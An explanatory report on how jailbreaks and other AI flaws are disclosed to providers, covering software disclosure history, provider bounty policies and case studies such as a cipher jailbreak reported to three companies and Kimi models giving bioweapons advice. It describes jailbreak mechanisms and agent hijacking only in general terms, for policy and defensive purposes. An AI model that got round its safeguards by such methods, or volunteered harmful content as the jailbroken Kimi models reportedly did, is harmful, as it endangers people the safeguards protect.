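# Reporting Jailbreaks to AI Providers That May Not Respond

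## Jailbreaks, vulnerability reports and the assumption that providers will act

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures meant to prevent misuse. Researchers look for jailbreaks much as security researchers look for software flaws, and they have borrowed a convention for reporting them. They usually tell the provider (the company that develops the model or offers it to users) privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish. This convention makes sense only if the provider reads the report and acts on it. Software researchers argued for years about what to do when a provider doesn't, and AI researchers have inherited the rules that resulted.

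### What a jailbreak gets past

A provider can protect a model with several layers of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, and it may add classifiers, separate programs that read the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks dangerous. It may also monitor accounts for signs of misuse and limit who can use its most capable models. A jailbreak has to get past every layer between the user and the answer, which on some models is only the refusal training.

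*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early academic study of why jailbreaks work, gives a definition that is still useful. The attacker wants an answer to a request that the provider trained the model to refuse, so the attacker submits a modified version of the request. The attack succeeds if the model responds on topic. The attackers in the study had only an ordinary chat window and could not see the model's inner workings.

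The researchers traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. The second is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers less ground than the rest of a model's training, so a request in an unusual form can draw on abilities that safety training didn't cover. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts the researchers tried against the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models of the day, including all 32 prompts drawn from the two companies' own safety testing. Those models are long obsolete, so the success rate is more dated than the explanation.

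Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call a jailbreak "universal" only if it consistently defeats safeguards across a wide variety of harmful requests. A narrow jailbreak gets one forbidden answer, or answers in one field. Narrow jailbreaks can still have serious consequences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount how an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. But a universal jailbreak is harder to report well, because the finder's examples show only a fraction of what it unlocks. If it also works on other companies' models, the finder has several providers to notify.

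### How software security settled on deadlines

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a security flaw told the software company privately and waited. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, opened in 1988 and became the clearing house for such reports. It verified them, alerted the companies and published the details once a fix was available. Schneier (2001) pointed out in *Crypto-Gram*, his newsletter on computer security, that because CERT/CC would not publish without a fix, a company lost nothing by never producing one. Some companies threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

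Frustrated researchers went to the other extreme and published flaws openly, a practice called full disclosure. The mailing list Bugtraq, which began in 1993, was from the start an open forum for discussing flaws without restraint, according to an article published by USENIX (1999), an association for computing professionals. Full disclosure embarrassed companies into fixing flaws, but it also revealed those flaws to attackers. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the practice "information anarchy" and listed computer worms that had exploited flaws researchers had already demonstrated.

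Schneier replied that attackers often knew of a flaw months or years before the company did, and that a return to secrecy would bring back denial and inaction. But he conceded a good deal to Culp. He thought it irresponsible to hand out ready-made attack tools, and he wanted researchers to warn the company, set a publication date a few weeks away, and stick to it.

An early version of that compromise appeared in 2000, when a researcher known as "rain forest puppy" posted a policy to Bugtraq that gave companies five working days to answer a report. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that companies only had to make contact within that time and keep in touch, not fix the flaw. CERT/CC (2000) changed its practice the same year, announcing that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported at the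 time that CERT/CC would continue to withhold "exploits", the working code that shows how to use a flaw.

The compromise was usually called "responsible disclosure" until 2010, when Microsoft began promoting the less loaded term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the company privately, then publishes after a fix or an agreed period. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, treat it as the field's accepted best practice.

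Who should set the publication date remained contentious. In 2014, Google formed Project Zero, a team that looks full-time for unknown flaws in anyone's software. By then, its researchers had spent more than a decade trying a form of coordinated disclosure that let the company decide when to publish. Project Zero (2019) recalled that many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team gave every company the same 90-day deadline.

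### The rules now in force

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still calls for publication 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch is available. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changes to an industry standard or to the core of an operating system. It may also decline a case because the flaw is not severe enough or because it lacks the staff, and it does not guarantee that it will publish every report it receives.

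CERT/CC will publish a vulnerability even if the company responsible does not respond. It first tries to alert "downstream" companies, which build the faulty software into their own products, and sends the silent company a reminder. For finders dealing with a company on their own, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines when a company that once replied has become non-responsive. The finder must have tried repeatedly to reach the company and heard nothing for at least two weeks. In addition, an agreed publication date must have passed or, if none was set, six weeks must have passed since the company's last reply. The finder may then publish, preferably after sending the company a copy a few days ahead, or may ask a coordinator to step in. If the company has examined the report and explicitly declined to act, CERT/CC considers the finder's implied obligation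 to it at an end.

Project Zero changed its disclosure rules on 13 November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team now publishes details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. The period drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team no longer allows a further 30 days for users to install a patch, or a short grace period for companies that are nearly ready. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting fall under a separate Google policy. The team may also publish early if the company asks it to or if others have already made the details public, and it still expects to grant rare exceptions for hardware.

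Under these rules, publication no longer depends on anything the company does, including whether it responds. The public can also see that a company has stayed silent, because Project Zero now announces within about a week of each report which company received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires, a practice introduced by Willis (2025). Project Zero withholds the technical details until the deadline.

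Silvanovich gives two reasons for the shorter periods. Language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner, and they have increased the number of flaws Project Zero reports so much that negotiating over each one is becoming unmanageable. The companies that Project Zero consulted worried that a sudden change would expose users while they were still improving their processes. They also warned that some companies might stop trying if they could not meet the deadline, which is partly why the team is cutting the period in stages.

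Anthropic has made a similar change. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, it has cut the time it allows for a patch from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The policy covers flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software and doesn't set a deadline for Anthropic to deal with jailbreaks that others find in Claude.

### The terms of the bargain

A company that wants to hear about flaws publishes a disclosure program, which provides a channel for reports and rules about which ones the company will consider. Reports that the rules exclude are out of scope. A program that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty. Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes the exchange behind such programs, in which the company pledges to respond promptly and fix the flaw in a sensible time, and in return asks finders for reasonable notice before they publish.

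An embargo is the period during which a finder agrees to stay quiet. CERT/CC describes it as a courtesy from the finder to the company, unless the two have signed something binding. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a binding contract that forbids the finder to reveal whatever it covers. Unlike an embargo, which runs out, an NDA can last indefinitely and still cover a flaw after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI bounties have replaced embargoes with NDAs.

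Finders also need protection, since testing a system's defenses often breaks its terms of use and may break the law. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow its stated rules. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that in July 2026 American, British, Dutch and Japanese security agencies jointly urged software makers to include a safe harbor in their vulnerability reporting programs. A coordinator is an independent body, such as CERT/CC, that passes reports to the affected companies and manages publication. Taking a report to a coordinator because the company has failed to act is a form of escalation.

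### What the convention assumes of the recipient

AI researchers adopted coordinated disclosure early, and at first it seemed to carry over well enough. Before publishing *Jailbroken* in 2023, Wei and his co-authors sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies acknowledged the work. *Jailbroken* describes the strongest attacks only conceptually and leaves out the exact prompts, to make misuse harder while the companies dealt with the problem. Both sides did roughly what coordinated disclosure expects of them, although the paper's disclosure statement records no fix.

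An exchange like that leads to a safer model only if five things are true of the company that receives the report, and any of them could be false when the report describes a jailbreak.

The company needs a reporting channel that covers the finding. Most disclosure programs grew up around break-ins, such as stolen data, hijacked accounts, or code running where it should not. A jailbreak may involve none of these, since the user may simply have logged in properly and typed a prompt that the model answered. Such programs can easily treat jailbreaks as out of scope, which leaves the finder with a general mailbox or a feedback button under the answer. CERT/CC advises companies to treat an out-of-scope report like any other if they are able to fix the flaw, but a provider is free to ignore this advice.

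Someone competent has to read the reports. An engineer can usually confirm a software flaw by running the finder's demonstration. Checking a jailbreak may take two kinds of expertise, and few people have both. One is needed to reproduce the method on a model whose answers vary between attempts, and the other to judge whether an answer about, say, a pathogen would actually help anyone do harm. The reader may also have too many reports to check. Google's bounty program now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long.

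The company then has to accept that there is a defect. In ordinary software this is often easy to settle, because a vulnerability is, in Schneier's words, "a programming mistake" that nobody intended. A language model has no comparable specification, so its provider might say that the answer was wrong, that anyone could find it in a library, or that a model which refuses most of the time is working as intended. Researchers' measures of success leave room for these objections. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a successful attack, without grading its accuracy. That is reasonable for studying refusal, but a provider could look at the same answer and see nothing dangerous in it.

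An embargo assumes that the provider can fix the problem. A programmer can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines, but a jailbreak may not be traceable to particular lines, and Wei and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks are inherent in the way companies train models for safety. A provider might block the reported wording while a paraphrase still works. It would then be hard to say when the embargo should end, or whether the provider had kept to the agreement. Project Zero had a milder version of this problem with software that companies run on their own machines and never ship to users. It often had to argue over whether a bug was fixed, and under its new policy the answer no longer affects the disclosure date. A model that people can reach only through a provider's website is a similar case, though the provider can change it for everyone at once, without waiting for users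 to install anything. A provider that has released its model for anyone to download cannot do this, because it cannot recall the copies.

Last, the prospect of publication has to give the company a reason to act, which is the purpose of the deadlines. Project Zero estimated in 2025 that companies had fixed about 95% of the flaws it reported by the deadline, though how far that record applies to AI is disputed. The pressure depends on the company believing that the finder will publish. Someone with a universal jailbreak that elicits instructions for a weapon may be unwilling to, and the provider may well know that. Even Schneier, who favored full disclosure, opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that are hard to fix and would cause serious harm if exploited. By that standard, the threat of publication is weakest for the jailbreaks that most need fixing.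 A finder under an NDA cannot make the threat at all. A middle course is to announce that the jailbreak exists but keep the method private, though Schneier had seen companies respond to vague reports by claiming that the flaw was not real.

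## What providers have done with jailbreak reports

No public register shows how many jailbreaks finders have reported to AI providers or what the providers did next. Researchers have counted the published rules for reports at hundreds of companies, but these rules are only promises. A handful of finders have described what companies actually did with their reports, often in one paragraph of a longer paper, and nearly all of these accounts give only one side.

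### What companies say they will accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods carried out the first systematic study of how AI companies' disclosure policies treat AI flaws. They started with lists of products in nine AI categories, published for corporate buyers by the market research firm Gartner. After merging duplicates, they had 264 companies, including model providers, makers of AI applications and firms that sell tools for training models. They excluded businesses that had only put a chatbot on their website.

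To find a way to report a flaw to each company, the researchers searched the web and checked the company's own site, its security.txt file (a standard file in which a website's owner says where to send reports), and the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr. They found 168 policies. The other 96 companies, 36% of the total, had no reporting channel, not even a security email address. Two of those may have gone out of business, and the researchers accept that they may have missed some channels. They argue that anyone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too, which seems fair.

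They then searched the policies for terms related to AI. Only 48 companies, 18% of the 264, mentioned AI products or AI flaws. The researchers extracted 422 passages from these policies and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded 100 of the passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one of them coded the rest.

These totals make reporting a jailbreak look harder than it is, because many of the 264 companies don't develop models. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science platforms, and about half of the model providers mentioned AI in their policies. Someone who jailbreaks a well-known chatbot will usually find somewhere to report it. Missing channels are a bigger problem for someone who jailbreaks a smaller product built on another company's model, because they may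 not know which developer to contact instead.

A company with a reporting channel may still refuse reports of jailbreaks. Of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks in their policies, only three accepted reports of them. Google, for one, argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. Companies accepted reports of other AI flaws much more often. All nine that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it, as did nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. Ten of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the material a model reads.

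Only 11 of the 264 companies mentioned jailbreaks, so if two of the eight that refuse them changed their minds, the acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 45%. Seven companies in the sample refused every report of an AI flaw, and many more had no reporting channel, but others that didn't mention jailbreaks may accept them under general rules. Piao and colleagues cite the coding assistant Cursor, whose maker doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy but has patched one that let attackers run code through a prompt injection. Ten companies ran invitation-only programs whose rules the researchers couldn't see. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also be able to report it as harmful or insecure output, which policies accepted 10 times and excluded 12 times.

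The rules also change quickly. Tripadvisor, the first company in the sample to mention AI, did so in December 2018 to exclude its AI product from its bounty. More than 15 companies revised their AI rules between January and August 2025, when the study's data end. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks.

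Piao and colleagues counted Google and Meta among the nine companies that did most to encourage reports of AI flaws. So a company can run a well-organized program for such flaws, with worked examples and its own severity ratings, and still reject jailbreak reports.

Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% gave a timetable for responding to reports, about twice the share among policies that didn't. If a provider has put jailbreaks out of scope, that timetable presumably doesn't apply to someone who reports one, so the finder goes without a promised response time as well as a payment.

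### Where excluded reports go

Some companies that exclude AI problems from their main program accept reports of them through a separate channel. Piao and colleagues counted eight, including OpenAI, Cohere and GitHub, which directed finders to a web form, a feedback feature in the product or an email address, and paid nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic also run bounties for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but finders have to apply for a place and sign an NDA, and everyone else has to use the unpaid channels.

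Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting routes. A user can click a thumbs-down under an answer and label it offensive or unsafe, but Google doesn't acknowledge the click, and the user can't find out whether anyone acted on it. The user can instead fill out a legal form that asks why the content is unlawful in their country. Google warns on the form that submitting it guarantees nothing. Both routes let a user flag a single answer but not explain how the jailbreak works, which is a serious gap when the jailbreak is universal.

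By contrast, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have recommended making reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique ID, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

SpaceXAI's written policy is more promising. Its bounty rules exclude problems with its models but tell finders to send them to a dedicated safety address. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of several seriously harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply, according to the article the two published the following August.

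An automatic reply shows that the mailbox works, but not that anyone opened the email, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave leave open whether the jailbreak continued to work. Still, this is among the more damaging cases for a provider. The finder followed the company's own directions and described a grave risk with evidence attached, which rules out the usual excuses of a wrong address, a vague claim or trivial harm. However, a single email is little evidence of how SpaceXAI treats reports in general.

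### One jailbreak, three providers

It is hard to compare how providers handle jailbreak reports, because different people report different jailbreaks. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) largely avoids this problem. Rivasseau, of McGill University, found that disguising harmful requests with a cipher could get past the safeguards of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and told all three companies in the spring of 2026.

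Rivasseau contacted Anthropic first, writing to its user-safety address in April and again on 20 May, but received no meaningful feedback and found no other route for reporting a jailbreak. Rivasseau then collected the email addresses of Anthropic researchers from their published papers and wrote to them individually. One replied, and Rivasseau sent this person a detailed report and was assured that it would reach the relevant teams.

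OpenAI replied within days of Rivasseau submitting its content-report form on 20 May. After receiving a full transcript of the successful attack and an explanation of the research, the support staff thanked Rivasseau and said they had passed the findings to the teams responsible.

Google never replied. Rivasseau used the reporting tool inside Gemini twice on 20 May, with details and screenshots.

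OpenAI wrote back and Google did not, but the seriousness of the finding doesn't explain the difference. In Rivasseau's tests, the technique worked in all five attempts on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It worked in only one of five on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and became reliable there only when Rivasseau combined it with an already well-known jailbreak. Anthropic had a plausible reason to give the report low priority, since the worst results came from Claude Sonnet 4, which it was already retiring, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced little detail. The reporting channels also differed, in that OpenAI's form reached support staff who could reply, while a report sent through Google's tool may never have reached anyone whose job was to answer.

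Later changes to the models did not match the companies' correspondence with Rivasseau. By 5 June, Rivasseau had noticed that Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter answers to the attack, with less harmful detail. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model that does not let users switch off reasoning, the working-out a model does before it answers. Rivasseau had told Anthropic that compulsory reasoning was the easiest way to stop the attack in its existing form. Rivasseau records no change at OpenAI, the only company that had replied through its official channel.

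None of this proves that the reports caused the changes. Google adjusts its models often and may have had other reasons. Fable 5 came out less than three weeks after Rivasseau's second email to Anthropic, which left little time for an outsider to influence its design. Rivasseau hopes the report helped but acknowledges that models were moving towards compulsory reasoning anyway. The case does show that a finder can't tell whether a provider has acted just from whether it replied. Trying the jailbreak again, as Rivasseau did, is a better test, but models vary so much between attempts that a few failures are weak evidence of a fix.

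It also shows how much depends on reaching the right person. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that providers often gave them no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team, so they had to approach people they knew there. Rivasseau had no such contacts and got through by writing to strangers. Emails to Anthropic's official channel went unanswered, so a finder who gave up after two of them would have counted Anthropic as a provider that ignored the report.

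Other finders have been less specific. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University described the responses to their reports in 2025 as "underwhelming", which could mean anything from silence to a polite refusal. An account like Rivasseau's, which gives dates and channels, is much more useful.

### Moonshot replies after the BBC calls

Press attention appears to have been decisive in a case involving Moonshot AI, the Chinese provider of the Kimi models. bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) relays the BBC's reporting on the case. In July 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 Swarm into giving advice on biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the jailbroken models also offered suggestions on other harmful subjects without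 being asked.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and followed up a week later. It published its findings in a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email and just over the 45 days that CERT/CC allows. Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment that month. Moonshot then told the BBC it welcomed outside scrutiny, was holding an internal review and was talking to Mindgard.

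It isn't clear whether the BBC's approach or Mindgard's blog post worked. Both came in September, and if the blog post came first, Moonshot may have ignored that too. It also isn't clear that Moonshot read the emails and decided to ignore them. A company can miss two emails from a foreign firm it has never dealt with, whereas a call from the BBC tends to reach someone senior.

Moonshot also questioned the finding, at least implicitly, by telling Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. That may well be true, but a model could refuse nearly every plain request for weapons advice while complying with a disguised one. The refusal rate would be evidence against Mindgard's finding only if Moonshot had measured it on jailbreak attempts as strong as Mindgard's.

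Mindgard's case also has a gap, because the researchers did not establish whether the advice on weapons or assassinations would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Mindgard also believed that a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computers hosting it and connect to the internet, turning it into a base for cyberattacks. Most companies with disclosure programs would want to hear about that, whatever their rules on jailbreaks. If Mindgard raised it in July, a policy of ignoring harmful text is less likely to explain Moonshot's silence.

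Mindgard sells AI security testing and gains from the publicity, so its account calls for some caution. But Moonshot could easily dispute the main dates if they were wrong, and it doesn't seem to have done so. A graduate student with a narrow jailbreak probably can't interest the BBC the way a company with a press office and an alarming story about a Chinese chatbot can.

### Providers that engaged

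OpenAI's quick answer to Rivasseau has at least one precedent. In 2023, Wei and colleagues sent their early results to OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies acknowledged them. The best-documented cooperation, however, is between providers and testers they invited.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI staff used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used the vulnerabilities to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

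CAISI first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. Its staff later found that they could get around those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The full sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute has produced rapid feedback and real improvements. It says the work includes joint testing of its safeguards against biological misuse, which is close to what a jailbreak finder does.

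OpenAI has an incentive to present this as a success, but the detail about CAISI's early mistake is still useful. If an outsider had reported the same two flaws when they seemed harmless, the provider could reasonably have closed the report, and the outsider might never have found the combination that made them dangerous. CAISI had early access and ongoing contact with the company, so it could keep investigating after a discouraging first result.

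Invited testers don't always get what they want, either. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release for many of the leading developers. In his experience, the developers listen to FAR.AI but contest how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on any particular finding.

After the US government's intervention over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a program for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected providers about the jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

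On paper, Anthropic's program is much like coordinated disclosure in software, and it shows that a provider can run such a program for jailbreaks. How well it works is unclear, since neither Anthropic's critics nor its finders have yet published a record of how quickly it answers reports or how many it accepts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the program because of outside pressure, and the timing supports this. They also point out that the company's program for weapons-related jailbreaks is still closed and covered by an NDA. If they are right about the pressure, Anthropic and Moonshot both responded to outside pressure, Anthropic by changing its rules and Moonshot by answering one finder.

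### What finders' accounts leave out

Finders whose reports go well often have little to say in public, and some aren't allowed to discuss them. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, even fixed ones, without the company's consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Either company could accept a report, pay for it and fix the problem within a week without anyone outside knowing. Finders whom a provider ignores have usually signed nothing and are free to complain. This difference alone would make providers' conduct look worse in the public record than it is.

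The NDAs hide failures as well. If a provider wrongly rejects a participant's submission, or accepts it and then neglects it, the participant cannot publish the correspondence. Finders who get no answer and lose interest don't write papers about it. Nobody has the numbers to tell which effect is larger.

Companies and coordinators partly solve this problem for ordinary software by giving vulnerabilities public catalogue numbers, called CVEs, and often publishing a notice when a fix is ready. Rivasseau observes that jailbreaks don't receive CVEs and that developers often say nothing about them. Someone who reports a jailbreak can therefore see a safeguard improve without learning whether anyone read the report.

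Providers may stay silent for several reasons, and a silent provider may still have acted on the report. The two British agencies warned that sorting and managing such reports could carry significant overheads, so a provider might be reading them late or reading only some. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a less innocent motive, citing legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting their models' risks because the record could later help someone sue them for negligence. A provider with that worry might fix the jailbreak without answering the report, which from outside would look like what Rivasseau saw with Gemini. Or it might not look into the report at all. Nobody has produced direct evidence that fear of liability explains any of the silences described here, and a backlog of reports seems at least as likely.

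Two of the witnesses, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, are campaigning for an independent body to receive jailbreak reports, and the SpaceXAI case helps their argument. This doesn't make their account false, but it is a reason to give more weight to the parts that others could check, such as Google's feedback form, than to general statements about how providers behave.

These cases show that several large providers have left detailed reports sent through public channels unanswered, and that at least one has answered promptly. They are not enough to calculate a failure rate or to tell whether providers usually ignore jailbreaks or usually fix them.

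### Reports of other AI flaws

If providers neglect jailbreak reports because they concern jailbreaks, they would presumably handle reports of other flaws in the same products better. There is little evidence on whether they do, and it is mixed.

The more encouraging example is a privacy flaw that affected much of the industry. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone watching a user's internet connection could often tell what the user was discussing with a chatbot, despite encryption. Many providers send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption hides the content of each piece but not its size or timing, which form patterns that vary by topic.

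To test this, the researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and trained software to pick out conversations about it from among many ordinary questions. On 17 of the 28 models they tested, the software scored above 98% on a standard measure where 100% is perfect.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025, with technical descriptions and a demonstration for those who asked. They reported notifying 28 providers but may have been counting models, since the 28 models they tested came from only 11 hosting companies. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random amounts of padding to each piece of an answer to disguise its size. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, padding lowered the software's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Despite the small drop, the researchers judged that padding probably removed the practical risk from current techniques.

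In this case, a report led to a named fix that the finders could measure, which none of the jailbreak finders above can show. But the circumstances were unusually favorable. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had already introduced the same kind of padding after other researchers demonstrated a related attack. The flaw exposed users' private conversations to strangers, which no provider could call intended behavior. McDonald and Bar Or also work for Microsoft, one of the two companies they name as having acted.

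In an earlier case, Boucher and colleagues found that tiny, invisible changes in the way text is encoded could be used to attack commercial language-processing systems, and they reported this to the companies concerned. According to Piao and colleagues, the report received little response, and most of the model providers did not introduce fixes at the time. The weakness was technical and involved no forbidden subject matter, so the companies could not have objected that the same information was already publicly available. Their neglect of it suggests that some of the trouble with jailbreak reports comes from how AI companies handle outside reports in general.

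## Why providers treat jailbreaks differently from other security flaws

The largest providers have written rules that set jailbreaks apart from other security flaws. They pay for reports of flaws in their software but, with a few exceptions, refuse to pay for jailbreaks, so general carelessness with outside reports can't fully explain how they handle them. Their reasons make good sense when a jailbreak gets a chatbot to swear, but much less when it gets one to help with a biological weapon. The exceptions roughly follow that difference.

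### The case for exclusion

A security team handles defects one by one, and it can reproduce, fix and close each of them. In the 2025 rules of its security bounty, OpenAI argued that jailbreaks don't suit this process because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Dealing with them often takes substantial research, so OpenAI asked people to report them on a separate form that would reach the researchers who improve the model. It refused to pay for getting the model to say bad things or explain how to do bad things, unless the jailbreak also had a verifiable effect on the security of an OpenAI service.

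Google makes much the same argument. In October 2025 it opened a bounty for AI flaws that pays up to $30,000 for an outstanding report, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, although Google still encourages people to report them by other means, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google says it excludes them because fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

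Jailbreaks also differ from other security flaws in the harm they cause. A typical jailbreak gives an answer to one user and exposes nobody's data, which is Google's point about the user's own session.

The answer a jailbreak produces may also be of very little use. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of its AI products that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer available online, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* later repeated the exclusion. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it would not pay for, for example, a jailbreak that returns information easily found with a search engine.

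Van hamme, an outside researcher, wrote in *Jailbreaking* that companies don't care about jailbreaks and that he and his colleagues could not entirely disagree. An attacker who wants an unrestricted model can download one whose safeguards someone has already removed. Removing the safeguards takes effort once, whereas a jailbreak prompt needs reworking whenever the provider improves its defenses. Van hamme thought jailbreaks at the time revealed little that textbooks and search engines did not, but he expected this to change as models became more capable.

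That has changed for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, which shares an underlying model with Fable 5, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. As of June 2026, attackers could not download an equivalent model.

Anthropic doesn't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, partly because it thinks that making any model completely resistant is probably impossible, so it expects a steady supply of minor jailbreaks. It also sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets a blocked request answered may have reached only this margin. In that case a safeguard did fail, but the model only did routine defensive work that the classifier was set to block out of caution, so the finder and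 Anthropic can easily disagree about whether the report matters.

Anthropic excludes all jailbreaks from its security bounty. In rules published in May 2026, it asks people who find one to email it to a separate address with enough detail to reproduce the problem. SpaceXAI puts all "model issues" out of scope, and Meta has a similar exclusion.

### Where the reasons fit badly

These rules also catch flaws that harm people other than the user who triggers them. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied AI assistants that download software on request. The assistants often invented the software's address. An attacker who registered the invented address in advance could plant instructions there and take over the user's computer. This is not a jailbreak, since the user wants nothing forbidden and is the victim.

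Several companies rejected the report under the rules they use for jailbreaks. OpenAI cited its exclusion of anything to do with the content of prompts and answers. Anthropic cited a similar exclusion and sent the researchers to its address for model problems, but they had received no reply from that address by the time they wrote their paper. SpaceXAI also called the flaw a model issue. The researchers later received what reads like a standard acknowledgement from its safety address, saying that the company was processing the report and would get in touch if it needed more. Google instead filed a bug with the team responsible for the product and promised to tell the researchers what the team decided.

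Anthropic also objected that the assistants were other companies' products. That is a fair point, because an assistant's developer can reduce the problem by making it search for the right address before downloading anything. But the flaw clearly affected more than the attacker's own session. The companies seem to have classified the report by which part of the technology had failed, and therefore which team would handle it, rather than by who would be harmed.

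The session argument has the same weakness when a jailbreak gets a chatbot to help with a weapon. The user is then the attacker, and keeping other users' data safe doesn't protect the potential victims, who were never in the conversation.

Providers can also accept jailbreak reports even though models behave unpredictably. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts attacks that use planted text to hijack another person's AI agent, as long as they work at least half the time. A provider could set a similar threshold for jailbreaks and ask the finder for the results of repeated attempts.

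Providers can patch some jailbreaks individually. Anthropic trained a new classifier against one reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in under three weeks, though this doesn't show how well such fixes hold up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reasoning on this point, arguing that some methods let a provider block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty generally excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete remedy.

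### The bounties that do accept jailbreaks

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was about to test an invitation-only process. Anthropic and OpenAI now run permanent bounties for universal jailbreaks that elicit dangerous biological information.

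OpenAI made its version permanent on 9 July 2026 and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The finder has to get the model to answer a fixed set of biosafety questions. In the preceding round, a single prompt had to get the model to answer all five questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

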